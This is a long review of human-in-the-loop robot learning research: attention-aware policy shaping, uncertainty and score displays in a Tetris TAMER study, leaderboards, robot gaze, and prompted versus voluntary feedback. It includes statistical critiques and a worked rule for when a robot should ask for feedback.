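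Attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS) keeps two lists for each situation, one of actions the teacher has seen and one of actions that have received more praise than criticism. When someone is watching, the robot tries an action the teacher hasn't seen half the time and an approved one the other half. When nobody is watching, it sticks to approved actions. If the list it needs is empty, it uses ordinary policy shaping.

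In a simulation, the robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table without knocking it off. When the simulated teacher paid attention for only 20 of the 100 attempts, AMPS earned 44% more reward over the whole run than ordinary policy shaping. This advantage shrank as the teacher paid more attention, to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and 6% when the teacher never looked away.

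The results with people were inconclusive. The researchers analysed data from ten people, each of whom taught a real robot arm with one of the two methods and periodically went behind a curtain. The difference in reward between the methods was not significant, either over the 20 attempts in the laboratory (p = 0.79) or when the researchers continued the training in simulation (p = 0.085). The robot also didn't have to detect whether the teacher was paying attention, because the researchers had fixed the schedule in advance.

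In Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues' *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (2019), the robot had to detect whether its teacher was there to watch. Twelve people divided their time between teaching a robot arm to sort cups by colour and copying out lists of words. Each wore a red jacket, and an overhead camera checked for red in front of the robot's table before each action. In one round, they chose when to watch. In another, the robot called them over if it had no approved action for the situation and had given them a long enough break.

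When the robot called them, people gave feedback on an average of 3 of its 12 actions, compared with 5.8 when they chose for themselves. They also copied more words when the robot called them, 136 instead of 77. The researchers then continued the training in simulation and found no significant difference in how well the robot learned. But a real difference would have been hard to detect, because each round had only 12 actions and started with the same 47 actions of earlier training.

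When a watching teacher says nothing about an action, AMPS puts it on the "seen" list but not the approved one, so the robot will usually choose something else. This suits teachers who mostly praise. It would work badly for a teacher who speaks up only about mistakes, because the approved list would stay empty and the newer version would keep calling the teacher over.

A robot that can detect attention could use silence more precisely. Suppose again that the teacher mostly corrects and watches half the time, and says nothing while the robot takes the same correct action in the same situation ten times. On average, the teacher will have been watching for about four of the ten. If the robot can't tell which four, it gives each silence a weight of 1.4 to 1, for a total of about 32 to 1 in favour of the action. If it can tell, it ignores the other six and gives each of the four its full weight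 of 4 to 1, for a total of 256 to 1. Both totals assume that each silence is a separate judgement, which is optimistic, since a teacher who misses a mistake once may well miss it again.

Later work has looked at both the robot and the teacher. Sarraf (2024) extends AMPS, pointing out that it restricts an unwatched robot to actions the teacher has already praised. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sets out a framework for modelling the decisions people make when they teach robots. Staying silent is one of those decisions, and Loftin and colleagues' m⁺ and m⁻ are a very simple model of it. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studies what people infer about a robot's learning from its behaviour. It notes that teachers seem to expect a learner to respond to what they mean, rather than to add up rewards. If so, teachers may also expect the learner to understand why they have stopped giving feedback.

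A robot that uses a camera to look for the teacher's red jacket can detect whether the teacher is there, but not whether they are paying attention. It would count a bored teacher looking at a phone beside the table as present, and would give that teacher's silence the same weight as a satisfied teacher's.

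## What happens when the learner shows its uncertainty, its score or its rank?

A robot learner and its human teacher often have little information about each other. A classroom teacher can adjust the lesson when a pupil looks puzzled, asks a question or gets a mark, but a TAMER learner shows its teacher only its moves. After ten minutes of pressing keys to give feedback, the teacher may not be able to tell whether the last fifty presses changed anything, and so has a good reason to stop.

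Researchers have tried to keep people giving feedback by adding displays that show how unsure the learner is, how well it is scoring, or how it ranks against learners trained by other people. In the main experiments, teachers who saw such a display trained longer and pressed more keys. It is much less certain that their learners played better, and showing the learner's uncertainty may have made the feedback worse.

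### Two bar charts above a Tetris board

The most detailed evidence comes from the week-long online Tetris study with 51 people. Li, Hung and colleagues reported the main results in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), and Li and colleagues added more analysis in a 2015 article. Both reports describe the same people, so the article doesn't replicate the earlier findings.

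The researchers recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 from more than ten countries and randomly assigned them to three groups. They later removed 19 who had never started training or had come back with the wrong ID and so trained more than one learner. Of the 51 who remained, 16 used the plain interface as the control group, 19 saw the learner's uncertainty and 16 saw its score.

The uncertainty group saw a bar chart above the board that gained a new bar with every piece. Each new bar was pink and showed how unsure the learner was about the placement it was about to make. If the teacher responded, the program recalculated the uncertainty and redrew the bar in dark blue. The vertical axis was labeled only "high" and "low", without numbers. The score group saw a similar chart, but each bar showed how many lines the learner had cleared in a whole game.

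The researchers expected both displays to make people train longer, give more feedback and produce better learners. They also hoped the uncertainty bars would direct feedback to the boards where the learner most needed it. The learning program used neither set of numbers, so a display could affect the learner only by changing what the teacher did.

### More presses or more time

These are the results from the 2015 article, compared with the control group:

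| | Uncertainty bars | Score bars |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1.3 times (p = 0.05) | 2.2 times (p < 0.02) |
| Time steps trained | 2.7 times (p = 0.076) | 5.7 times (p < 0.01) |
| Key presses | 3.9 times (p < 0.02) | 1.7 times (p = 0.03) |
| Lines cleared per game at the end (control group: 926.5) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) |

The multiples in the table are uncertain because the wording behind them is ambiguous. The article has "1.3 times longer" where the 2013 report has "128% longer", which would normally mean 2.3 times as long. If Li and colleagues meant these phrases literally, every multiple in the table should be one higher.

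On either reading, the score bars kept people training for longer, while the uncertainty bars made them give feedback more often. Compared with the control group, the score group trained for far more time steps but pressed only 30% to 40% as many keys per step, and the uncertainty group pressed 30% to 40% more keys per step. The uncertainty group's feedback still declined, but much more slowly, and after step 6,000 they were giving more than either of the other groups.

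The evidence for these effects on engagement is reasonable but not overwhelming. Li and colleagues used one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, to 0.10 for the extra training time in the uncertainty group and 0.07 for the extra key presses in the score group, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. A few keen participants could also have raised the averages. The longest training lasted about 20,000 time steps, and one person training for that long adds more than 1,000 steps to the average of a group this small.

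The evidence that the displays changed how well the learners played is very weak. In the abstracts of both reports, Li and colleagues present the improvement with the score bars as a finding, but later in each report they acknowledge that neither difference in lines cleared was significant. Two-sided p-values would be about 0.53 for the score bars and 0.48 for the uncertainty bars. If a display had no effect, a gap at least this wide would appear in about half of such experiments. A two-sided test is the only fair one for the uncertainty bars, because the researchers had predicted that these learners would do better, and they did worse.

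Tetris scores make this kind of comparison especially noisy because a learner with a good policy can clear thousands of lines in a game. If one learner in a group of 16 clears 5,000 more lines per game, the group's average rises by about 312, which is nearly the entire gap of 315 between the score group and the control group. If the true effects are about as large as the observed ones, an experiment would need roughly 300 teachers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

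Li and colleagues also point out that, throughout training, the score group's learners did better than the control group's, and the uncertainty group's did worse. But the points on each curve come from repeated tests of the same few learners. When a teacher stopped early, the researchers carried that learner's final score forward to all later points. A single exceptional learner could therefore keep its group ahead for most of the graph.

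### A bar that any key press can shrink

The way the program calculated uncertainty suggests how the bars might have led people astray. It compared the current board with every board on which the teacher had already given feedback, found the three most similar, and combined their distances:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃.

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. The program calculated the distance between two boards by squaring their difference on each of 46 features, adding the squares and taking the square root.

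Suppose the three distances are 2, 4 and 6. The uncertainty is then 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.2. If the teacher presses a key, the current board joins the list of boards with feedback. The three smallest distances are now 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2.

The calculation doesn't depend on which key the teacher pressed or whether the judgement was right. The bar shrinks by the same amount whether the teacher praises or punishes a placement that buries three holes. The number therefore measures how much of the game the teacher has given feedback on, and the display can show very low uncertainty even when all the advice has been bad. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a crude measure because they wanted to see how people would react to a display of uncertainty, and expected this version to draw as much feedback as possible.

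The formula also tends to make tall stacks look unfamiliar. The 46 features include the square of each column's height, and unless the researchers rescaled them, which they don't mention, the squares dominate the distances. Raising a column from 2 rows to 3 increases its square by 5, but raising it from 15 to 16 increases it by 31. Two tall stacks that look almost identical can therefore be far apart in the formula. The learner would often have seemed most unsure when the stack was high and the game nearly lost, so teachers who tried to shrink the tallest bars would have put much of their effort into those moments.

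A different measure could compare the learner's predictions for its two best placements. The learner would count as unsure if it predicted +1.2 and +1.1, and as confident if it predicted +1.2 and −0.5. This is closer to what people usually mean by uncertainty, but a teacher could still make the learner look more confident by praising everything it does, because that would widen the gap between its top placement and the alternatives, whether or not the top placement was good.

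### Did the bars distract people?

Li and colleagues think that people in the uncertainty group began pressing keys to shrink the bars and lost sight of the game. They connect this with the management saying "you get what you measure". Each group worked on the measure it saw, either the score or the uncertainty.

To look for signs of this, they compared the boards on which each group gave feedback. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most across the data. The main combination accounted for 45% of the variation and roughly measured the height of the stack and the number of holes. The next accounted for 9.5% and measured the outline of the stack, from high in the middle (n-shaped) to high at the edges (u-shaped).

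For the first 300 time steps, the three groups responded to similar boards. After that, the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of outlines, including many n-shaped stacks, which Li and colleagues thought was unlikely to help the learner. The score group's feedback stayed closer to the middle of the range. People in the uncertainty group who responded more selectively had better learners.

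The researchers then simulated a distracted teacher. They took the real sessions from the control group and, at each step where the teacher had been silent, added a random press of the "good" or "bad" key with a fixed probability. They trained new learners on the altered records, ten times for each teacher. When this probability was 25%, the new learners' final scores and average uncertainty were both close to those of the real uncertainty group.

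Random responses at this rate do more damage when a teacher's real feedback has declined. Suppose a teacher gives a considered response to 40 placements out of 100 and presses at random on a quarter of the other 60. The random presses add 15 responses, so 27% of the total are meaningless. If the considered responses fall to 10, random presses on a quarter of the other 90 add about 22, more than twice the number of real ones. A display that makes people respond when they have nothing to say could therefore do the most harm late in a session, when a designer would most want to use it.

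The simulation gives only modest support to the idea that people were distracted. Li and colleagues tried six probabilities and chose the best fit. Final scores and uncertainty both generally fell as the probability rose, so a value that matched one was likely to come near the other. A probability of 25% fitted the uncertainty only in the first 400 steps. Later steps needed 50%, which would have produced much worse players than the real ones. Li and colleagues suggest that people became more distracted once their learners had stopped improving. The simulation also treats every silence as a neutral judgement, although a silent teacher may be satisfied or looking elsewhere. The drop of 281 lines that it reproduces may also be due to chance.

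The wider spread of feedback may also be a result of poor play rather than its cause. A learner that plays badly builds strange stacks, and its teacher can respond only to the boards that come up. Li and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that the groups had already begun to differ between steps 300 and 600, when their learners should still have been playing similarly. But the learners were also improving fastest during those steps, so some may already have been playing better than others.

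The uncertainty group also gave far more feedback, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme cases even when nothing else has changed. If values follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 4,000 about 3.6. Li and colleagues compared the groups by looking at plots, which makes it hard to allow for the difference in sample size. In the 2013 report, they also described the control group's feedback as much less selective than the score group's. If that is right, unselective feedback can't be the whole reason the uncertainty group's learners did worse than the control group's.

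The charts also differed in how quickly they responded. A press on the "good" or "bad" key changed the uncertainty chart immediately, but a teacher had to wait for cleared lines to see the score change. People may have kept pressing simply because they saw the chart respond. Researchers could test this with a fourth group, whose chart would show bars that shrink after every press but have no stated meaning. If this group pressed as often as the uncertainty group, the extra feedback would have little to do with wanting to help an unsure learner.

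Li and colleagues recorded every board, placement and key press, so their data could test distraction more directly. If people were trying to shrink the bars, they should have responded more often when the pink bar was tall. Their responses to those placements should also have been less accurate, and an expert player could judge that accuracy afterwards. Li and colleagues report neither comparison.

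The researchers also looked at personality, using a questionnaire that 38 people completed. In the uncertainty group, people who rated themselves as more empathetic had learners that played worse (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). In the score group, more empathetic people gave more feedback (r = 0.60, p = 0.024). But the researchers tested 24 correlations, and none meets the p-value of about 0.002 that a common correction for multiple comparisons would require. They had expected competitiveness to matter for the score bars, but it made no significant difference to anything they measured.

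The 2015 article's practical advice is more convincing than its explanation. Li and colleagues conclude that encouraging more feedback helps only if teachers don't feel forced to respond when they have no strong opinion. A designer can act on this without knowing exactly why the uncertainty group's learners cleared fewer lines, for example by choosing a measure that doesn't improve when the teacher presses keys at random.

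### Competing with friends

Score bars let people compare a learner only with its own past performance. *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which 85 people trained Tetris players through a Facebook app. One group had no display, and a second had score bars. A third had score bars and a leaderboard ranking their learner against those of their Facebook friends and everyone else using the app. A fourth had all this and also received Facebook notifications about their rank when they were away from the app.

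People in the two groups with a leaderboard trained for more time steps and gave feedback on more of them than people in the other two groups, and their learners cleared more lines. Li and colleagues compared the amount of training across groups using a test based on ranks instead of averages, so a few unusually keen people could not have produced the result by themselves. The 2014 report doesn't separately compare the score bars with no display, so it doesn't show whether displaying the score was enough to improve the learners.

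The group that received notifications had a higher mean training time than the group with only the leaderboard, because a few people trained for much longer, but its median was lower. Notifications may encourage people who already want to win and do nothing for the others, or even put them off. With groups this small, the lower median could also be due to chance.

To see whether people paid attention to the rankings, the researchers counted how often each person moved the mouse pointer over the leaderboard's tabs. More than half did so at least once. Those who did so more often tended to train for more time steps (r = 0.60 with the leaderboard alone and 0.89 with notifications) and to have better learners (r = 0.72 and 0.67, respectively).

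These correlations are high, but they don't show that looking at the leaderboard made people train more. Someone who spends three hours in the app has more chances to move the mouse over a tab than someone who leaves after five minutes. A person whose learner is doing well also has more reason to check its rank. The number of notifications correlated much less with how much people trained. Its correlation with the number of time steps was not significant (r = 0.18, p = 0.39), and its correlation with the number of steps that received feedback was moderate (r = 0.41, p = 0.04).

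Later reports on the same 85 people changed the conclusion about notifications. In the earlier 2014 report, Li and colleagues found that notifications led to more training but not to better learners, and could not explain why. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014) repeats this result and suggests that some people were training a more complex behaviour, suited to a different way of scoring the game. In the abstract of the journal version, *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (2017), Li, Whiteson and colleagues conclude that notifications did improve learning. They add that learners from both leaderboard groups could do better under a scoring system their teachers might have been aiming for.

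Neither abstract describes that scoring system, but many versions of Tetris give a bonus for clearing several lines at once. To earn it, a player builds up every column except one, which is riskier than clearing each line as soon as possible. A teacher who wanted the bonus might produce a learner that clears fewer lines but scores more points. It is reasonable to look for this, since teachers in the museum study also seemed to set their own goals. But choosing a new scoring system after seeing disappointing results gives researchers more ways to find an improvement, so the 2017 conclusion needs a new experiment with the scoring fixed in advance.

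The leaderboard seems to have had a larger effect on Facebook than in the museum, where visitors trained for at most 15 minutes and any increase in feedback was small. Facebook users could come back later, and a drop in the rankings gave them a reason to. If that explains the difference, a leaderboard mainly prevents dropout and would help less when someone's attention fades mid-session. The published Facebook results can't confirm this, because they give totals for each person and don't show how the feedback rate changed over time.

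### Showing what the learner is about to do

A robot with a head and eyes can show that it is unsure without a bar chart. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) watched people use rewards and punishments to train a character in a video game. They then proposed letting people guide the learner as well as judge it, and adding behaviour that makes its state easier to read. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, argues that people who aren't experts will naturally teach machines with the social skills they use on each other. In Thomaz and Cakmak's (2009) diagram of machine learning with a human teacher, the person supplies guidance and the machine makes its state visible in return.

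The website CogSci Summaries describes two tests with a virtual robot called Sophie. In one, people who could guide Sophie's next action as well as reward her last one taught the task with 39% fewer actions. In the other, everyone could give guidance, but for some people Sophie also paused and looked at an object before using it, and she looked longer when she was less certain.

Later papers disagree about whether Sophie's gaze made her learn faster. According to Li and colleagues' 2015 article, it reduced unnecessary guidance but did not further improve her learning. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, the 2019 paper on teaching a robot by example, says that gaze helped people give more informative rewards, which sped up learning. Both papers agree that gaze changed what people contributed. If gaze did reduce unnecessary guidance, people gave less input for a good reason, but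 a designer who counted only responses would have mistaken the drop for a loss of engagement.

When Sophie hesitated, her teachers could also point her to the right object before she acted. A Tetris teacher who sees a tall pink bar can't tell the learner where to put the piece, and can only press "good" or "bad" after the placement. If the placement is neither, a press shrinks the bar but teaches the learner nothing useful. Displays of uncertainty may therefore suit advice better than evaluative feedback, though nobody in the Tetris study could give advice.

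The 2019 paper tests a display that shows the learner's best guess. In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The teacher chose an object, and the program moved it to the correct bin. With the display on, the character first went to the bin it expected to be correct and announced its guess. In one version, it also moved more slowly when it was less confident.

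A teacher can't improve the learner's displayed guesses by giving more examples of what it already knows. When the character started out strongly expecting every object to go in the nearest bin, its wrong guesses about the outer ring showed people what to teach. They gave more examples from the outer ring, and the character sorted objects more accurately. When it started with no strong expectations, the display made no difference to its accuracy but gave people a better idea of what it had learned. When it couldn't perceive shape, and so couldn't learn the outer-ring rule, its accuracy was lower with the display.

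Everyone taught without the display first and with it second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. But people had already done a practice task and passed a quiz on the rules, and only one of the three kinds of learner became more accurate in the second round. The statistical test for accuracy has 1,925 degrees of freedom, although there were only 87 people, so it appears to treat many measurements from the same person as independent, which would make the p-values too small.

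People taught equally well whether or not the character varied its speed to show its confidence, although those who saw it move at a constant speed tended to overestimate how well it had learned the rule for the outer ring. A teacher can use a wrong guess to choose the next example, but a slow movement shows only that the learner needs help with something.

The same researchers then tried the idea with a PR2, a large two-armed robot, and 17 students. The robot turned its head towards the bin it predicted, and nobody told the students why. Nine worked out that the robot was showing its prediction. The other eight thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to show that it had understood. The robot learned significantly better with gaze than without it when taught by the nine who had worked it out (p = 0.01), but not when taught by the other eight. Almost nobody noticed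 that the head moved at different speeds.

People who worked out the gaze may also have been more attentive teachers to begin with, so the difference between the two groups doesn't prove that understanding the gaze mattered. Still, a designer could avoid much of the confusion by telling people what the gaze means. A teacher who mistakes a wrong guess for a sign that the robot has understood may stop teaching just when it most needs correcting.

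Other researchers have studied how such cues look to people who aren't teaching. *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions of a learner robot* reports an online experiment with 167 people, who were asked to imagine that they had taught a robot that was practising a physical task. The researchers varied where the robot looked and how it moved its arms. The experiment can show which movements make a robot seem interested or competent, but not whether they would lead people to give it more or better feedback.

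A display of the learner's progress can also mislead people if it is based on situations they have just seen. Solomon and colleagues found that people often missed harmful updates on the grid they had just been correcting. The Tetris score bars have a similar weakness because they show scores from games the teacher has just watched. A household robot could instead show its teacher how it performs in a room where it hasn't recently been corrected, so that any improvement the teacher sees is less likely to be limited to the room where the corrections were made.

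## What happens when the learner asks for feedback?

When a learner only displays its uncertainty, the teacher still has to decide whether to respond. A learner can also ask for feedback directly, through a question on a screen or a spoken request. It may ask about one action ("Was that right?") or just remind the teacher to give feedback.

People usually respond when the learner asks for feedback. It is less clear whether this feedback is as useful as the feedback they volunteer, and in the most recent experiment it probably wasn't.

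### Sorting crates beside a robot

Coroiu and colleagues reviewed robot studies and also ran an experiment that directly compared prompted and voluntary feedback. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought them unsorted crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots on the way. Participants also had to judge how much room the robot left around people and other robots. A pop-up displayed the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with thumbs-up and thumbs-down options.

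The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. For 21 people, the pop-up appeared after every third crate the robot took to the belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they liked by pressing a button.

| Average per person | Prompted | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of responses that were positive | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Negative responses (approximate) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

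The last row is only a rough guide because it comes from multiplying the averages above it. It suggests that prompts raised the amount of feedback by three quarters but halved the number of complaints. All the extra feedback was approval, which is of little use to a robot that needs to learn when it makes people uneasy.

Prompted feedback also reflected people's sense of safety less well than voluntary feedback did. After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. In the voluntary group, each extra unit on the safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. In the prompted group, it multiplied them by only 1.07, so people who had felt unsafe approved of the robot almost as often as everyone else. The ratio between these two figures has a 95% credible interval from about 1.1 to 6.7, so we can be fairly confident that voluntary feedback tracked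 perceived safety better, but not how much better.

Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that voluntary feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, which they calculated from how soon the robot would have hit someone. Their estimates for danger to the participant don't support this. As the danger rose, prompted responses became slightly less positive, as one would expect, while voluntary responses hardly changed. The difference between the groups could also be zero.

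The prompt's timing may explain much of why it performed poorly. It appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, when people had a reason to be pleased with it. Someone who had flinched at a near miss a minute earlier might well have answered about the delivery instead, whereas a person in the voluntary group could complain at once. The experiment tested only one poorly timed prompt, and a prompt straight after a near miss might have drawn more complaints.

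The question's wording may also have discouraged complaints. The robots stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" to prevent a collision, even when it felt too close. Both groups answered the same question, so the wording alone can't explain the gap between them. But people who opened the pop-up because the robot had startled them already knew what they wanted to report, whereas those interrupted while sorting crates may have relied more on the literal question.

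These averages leave out the four people who gave no feedback, and the researchers did not report which group those people were in. If all four were in the voluntary group, including them would lower its average to about 4.5 responses. The study would then understate the benefit of prompts, which are meant partly for people who would otherwise stay silent. If all four were in the prompted group, its average would fall to about 7.7, and this would mean that some people ignore every prompt.

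Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference between the groups in mental workload or time per response. They conclude that prompts produced more data without extra effort. But if people give three quarters more responses and each takes as long as before, they spend more time on feedback in total. The workload estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

Sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, so people saw a prompt about once every hundred seconds. That is probably too few prompts over too short a time to tire anyone. The published results give only totals for the whole session, so they don't show whether people volunteered less feedback over time or answered prompts more automatically. The researchers also didn't ask whether people would have been willing to continue.

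### Reminders in the middle of a game

A general reminder leaves the teacher free to choose what to comment on. Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested spoken reminders with 71 people in *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*. Participants played a Space Invaders game with a Nao robot, like the one in the group's later study of players' facial expressions. Players knew that the robot would not change during the session and that the researchers would use their feedback to improve it later.

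Each person played six games of about a minute and a half. In the third and fourth games, the robot crossed to the player's side of the screen to help. It gave one reminder per game, just before its first crossing for half the players and just after it for the other half. In these reminders, the robot told some players that feedback would make it a better player, and others that feedback would make "us" a better team.

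The reminder had an immediate effect. When the first group heard theirs, the second group was watching the robot do the same thing without a reminder. Over the next ten seconds, people who had just heard the reminder gave feedback at a rate of 22.3 presses a minute, compared with 6.9 for the others (p = 0.0005). They also took an average of 3.2 seconds to press a key, compared with 12.2 seconds for the others.

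Over ten seconds, those rates amount to 3.7 and 1.1 presses, so one reminder produced between two and three extra presses. Over whole games, the timing of the reminder made no significant difference to the number of presses. People averaged about 13 presses a game and varied greatly, so a few extra presses would be hard to detect. Some players may also have given feedback earlier than they otherwise would have, rather than giving more. Because everyone heard a reminder in both games, the whole-game comparison can't show whether a reminder is better than no reminder.

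Reminders worked better before the robot changed its behaviour than afterwards. In the ten seconds after a reminder, people made 22.0 presses a minute if it came before the change and 12.0 if it came after (p = 0.02). Candon and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people would have something to judge after the change. They suspect that the early reminder drew people's attention to the new behaviour as it began. By the time of the late reminder, the robot had gone back to its own side and was doing nothing new.

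The second reminder had less effect than the first. In the ten seconds after a reminder, the feedback rate was 19.8 presses a minute in the third game and 14.2 in the fourth. Candon and colleagues suggest that reminders become less effective with repetition, which would be a problem for a robot that needs them often. But the robot's new behaviour was less surprising the second time, so people may have had less to respond to.

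The timing results also call for caution because the two groups already differed in how much feedback they gave during the first two games, before anyone had heard a reminder (p = 0.003). The researchers adjusted for four characteristics that accounted for this difference, including agreeableness and the amount of feedback people gave in the tutorial. But they chose these characteristics after noticing the problem, which makes the adjusted results less reliable. The immediate effect is large enough that it probably holds despite this problem, but the smaller differences may not.

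Talking about the team improved people's opinion of the robot and of their own contribution, though it did not increase feedback. People found the robot less annoying (1.8 out of 7, compared with 2.4) and agreed more strongly that their feedback was helpful (5.7, compared with 4.9). Candon and colleagues think this could encourage people to keep giving feedback in longer sessions. Their own sessions lasted about 35 minutes, including the questionnaires, and they did not measure the quality of the feedback.

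### Asking always, sometimes or only when invited

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) varied how often a robot asked questions. They had 24 people teach Simon, a humanoid robot, to recognise pictures made of two paper shapes, such as a "house", which was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. The teacher put two shapes on the table and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking whether they did.

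The teachers labelled examples rather than judging the robot's actions, so this isn't quite the feedback that TAMER uses. Simon asked for particular examples, with questions such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" Teachers did not have to comply.

Each person taught Simon four times. In one session it asked no questions, and in another it asked one after every label. In a third, it asked only when the teacher's last example had added nothing or when few useful examples remained. In the fourth, it waited for the teacher to say, "Simon, do you have any questions?" Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, a doctoral thesis, gives these figures for the experiment:

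| When Simon asked | Teachers who taught the concept exactly | Accuracy (F1 score) | Who was in control (1 = teacher, 7 = robot) | Enjoyment (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 of 24 | 77.8% | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| After every label | 24 of 24 | 100% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Sometimes | 23 of 24 | 98.6% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Only when invited | 20 of 24 | 97.5% | 3.3 | 6.0 |

(The F1 score counts both the houses that Simon missed and the other pictures it mistook for houses.)

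Simon learned far better when it could ask questions, though how often it asked made no significant difference. Questions helped partly because they kept people from stopping too soon. Teachers apparently took a question as a sign that Simon had more to learn. They overestimated how much it had learned when it asked no questions, but when it did ask, they underestimated its progress and kept teaching after it knew the whole concept, so the questions saved no time overall.

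Practice may account for some of the improvement, because everyone taught the version without questions first. Each version also had its own concept. Simon always learned "house" without questions and "snowman" with constant questions, and some concepts may have been easier or more fun to teach. That possibility matters most for the small differences in enjoyment between the three versions with questions.

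When they had to choose, two thirds of the teachers preferred inviting questions to letting Simon decide when to ask. The rest preferred to let Simon decide because it took less effort or felt more balanced. Several people felt that constant questions left them only a minor role, and some complained of being bombarded. But one person found constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think", and another called the version with no questions "very dull".

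Bignold and colleagues give a harsher account of such research, saying that people became bored and frustrated when a learner kept asking questions, and that some said they would "turn their brain off". In the 2010 experiment, however, people rated constant questions slightly more enjoyable on average than no questions. The complaints show that constant questions annoy some teachers, but we can't tell whether most would give up, because nobody measured how long they would put up with the questions.

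Answering without thinking did little harm in this task because a whiteboard beside Simon showed teachers each definition, which was all they needed to label a house correctly. In the crate-sorting experiment, by contrast, people had to remember how the robot had moved while they were doing something else, and an absent-minded answer could easily be wrong.

People answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly, though Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share if it asked fewer. Simon could only ask to swap one of the two shapes at a time, so it sometimes had to request an example that taught it nothing on the way to a useful one. These pointless requests were more common when Simon asked less often. When Simon decided for itself when to ask, most of the questions people declined were pointless. Teachers evidently noticed some of these, and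 may have become less willing to answer the good questions too. A teacher who had already worked out a sequence of examples may also have resented the interruption.

A learner's questions don't help it if people don't recognise them as questions. In a small pilot study reported in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had the robot Simon ask by pointing at one shape, looking towards a possible replacement and lighting its ears in the replacement's colour. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures did not understand them, and one thought that red ears meant Simon was angry. These five spent an average of 32 minutes teaching four concepts, compared with 20 minutes for the two who understood. Two other people, who taught a version that asked nothing, took 25 minutes.

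Both people who understood the gestures wanted more control over the lesson. One had stopped keeping track of what Simon knew. When Simon stopped asking questions, this person became sceptical and gave it a series of tests. The other admitted sometimes answering out of pity. The pilot had only nine participants, too few to establish how common these reactions are. A designer might still conclude that a robot should say when it has finished asking, and why.

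### Deciding whether to ask

In the thesis, Cakmak proposes a rule for robots that ask only some of the time. The robot asks only if it estimates that it would learn more from its best question (U_q) than from whatever example the teacher would choose next (U_0), so a robot with an excellent teacher should rarely ask.

This rule treats questions as free. A designer could add a cost for interrupting the teacher, so that the robot asks only if

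U_q − U_0 > c_k,

where c_k is the cost of the kth question. The cost should probably rise with k, since a tenth interruption is likely to be more irritating than the first.

The same idea works for "good" and "bad" feedback if we measure information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the learner thinks there is a probability p that its action was good, a reliable answer is worth

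H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50% but only 0.47 when p is 90%, because the answer will probably confirm what the learner already believes.

The teacher might also respond without being asked. If the chance of this is v, waiting is worth v × H(p) on average, and asking adds (1 − v) × H(p). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first question costs 0.1 bits and each later one costs 0.1 more. Over a session in which voluntary feedback fades, the robot might face these six decisions:

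| Decision | Chance the action was good | Value of an answer | Chance of voluntary feedback | Gain from asking | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 2 | 90% | 0.47 | 60% | 0.19 | 0.20 | No |
| 3 | 70% | 0.88 | 40% | 0.53 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 4 | 80% | 0.72 | 20% | 0.58 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 5 | 90% | 0.47 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.40 | No |
| 6 | 50% | 1.00 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | Yes |

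At the fifth decision, the robot stays silent because it has already asked three questions. If the same situation had come up first, the gain of 0.38 would have outweighed the penalty of 0.10 for asking. With these penalties, the robot will never ask more than nine questions, because the tenth would carry a penalty of one bit, and no yes-or-no answer is worth more than that. A household robot that learns over months would need a penalty that falls again after a period without questions.

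The rule makes the robot ask more questions as voluntary feedback fades. The robot most needs answers then, but the teacher may also be least patient. A designer could raise the rule's penalty for interrupting whenever the teacher ignores a question or takes longer than usual to answer. None of the experiments described here measured the burden of an interruption, so any starting value for the penalty would be a guess.

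The table's figures also hold only if prompted answers are as reliable as voluntary ones, and the crate-sorting experiment gives reason to doubt that. Suppose a teacher answers half of all prompts with an automatic "good" and the other half correctly. When the learner considers both judgements equally likely, an answer then provides only 0.31 bits of information instead of 1. At the first decision in the table, waiting provides an expected 0.60 bits, because this teacher has a 60% chance of volunteering an honest judgement. The robot would therefore learn more by waiting, even if asking had no other drawback.

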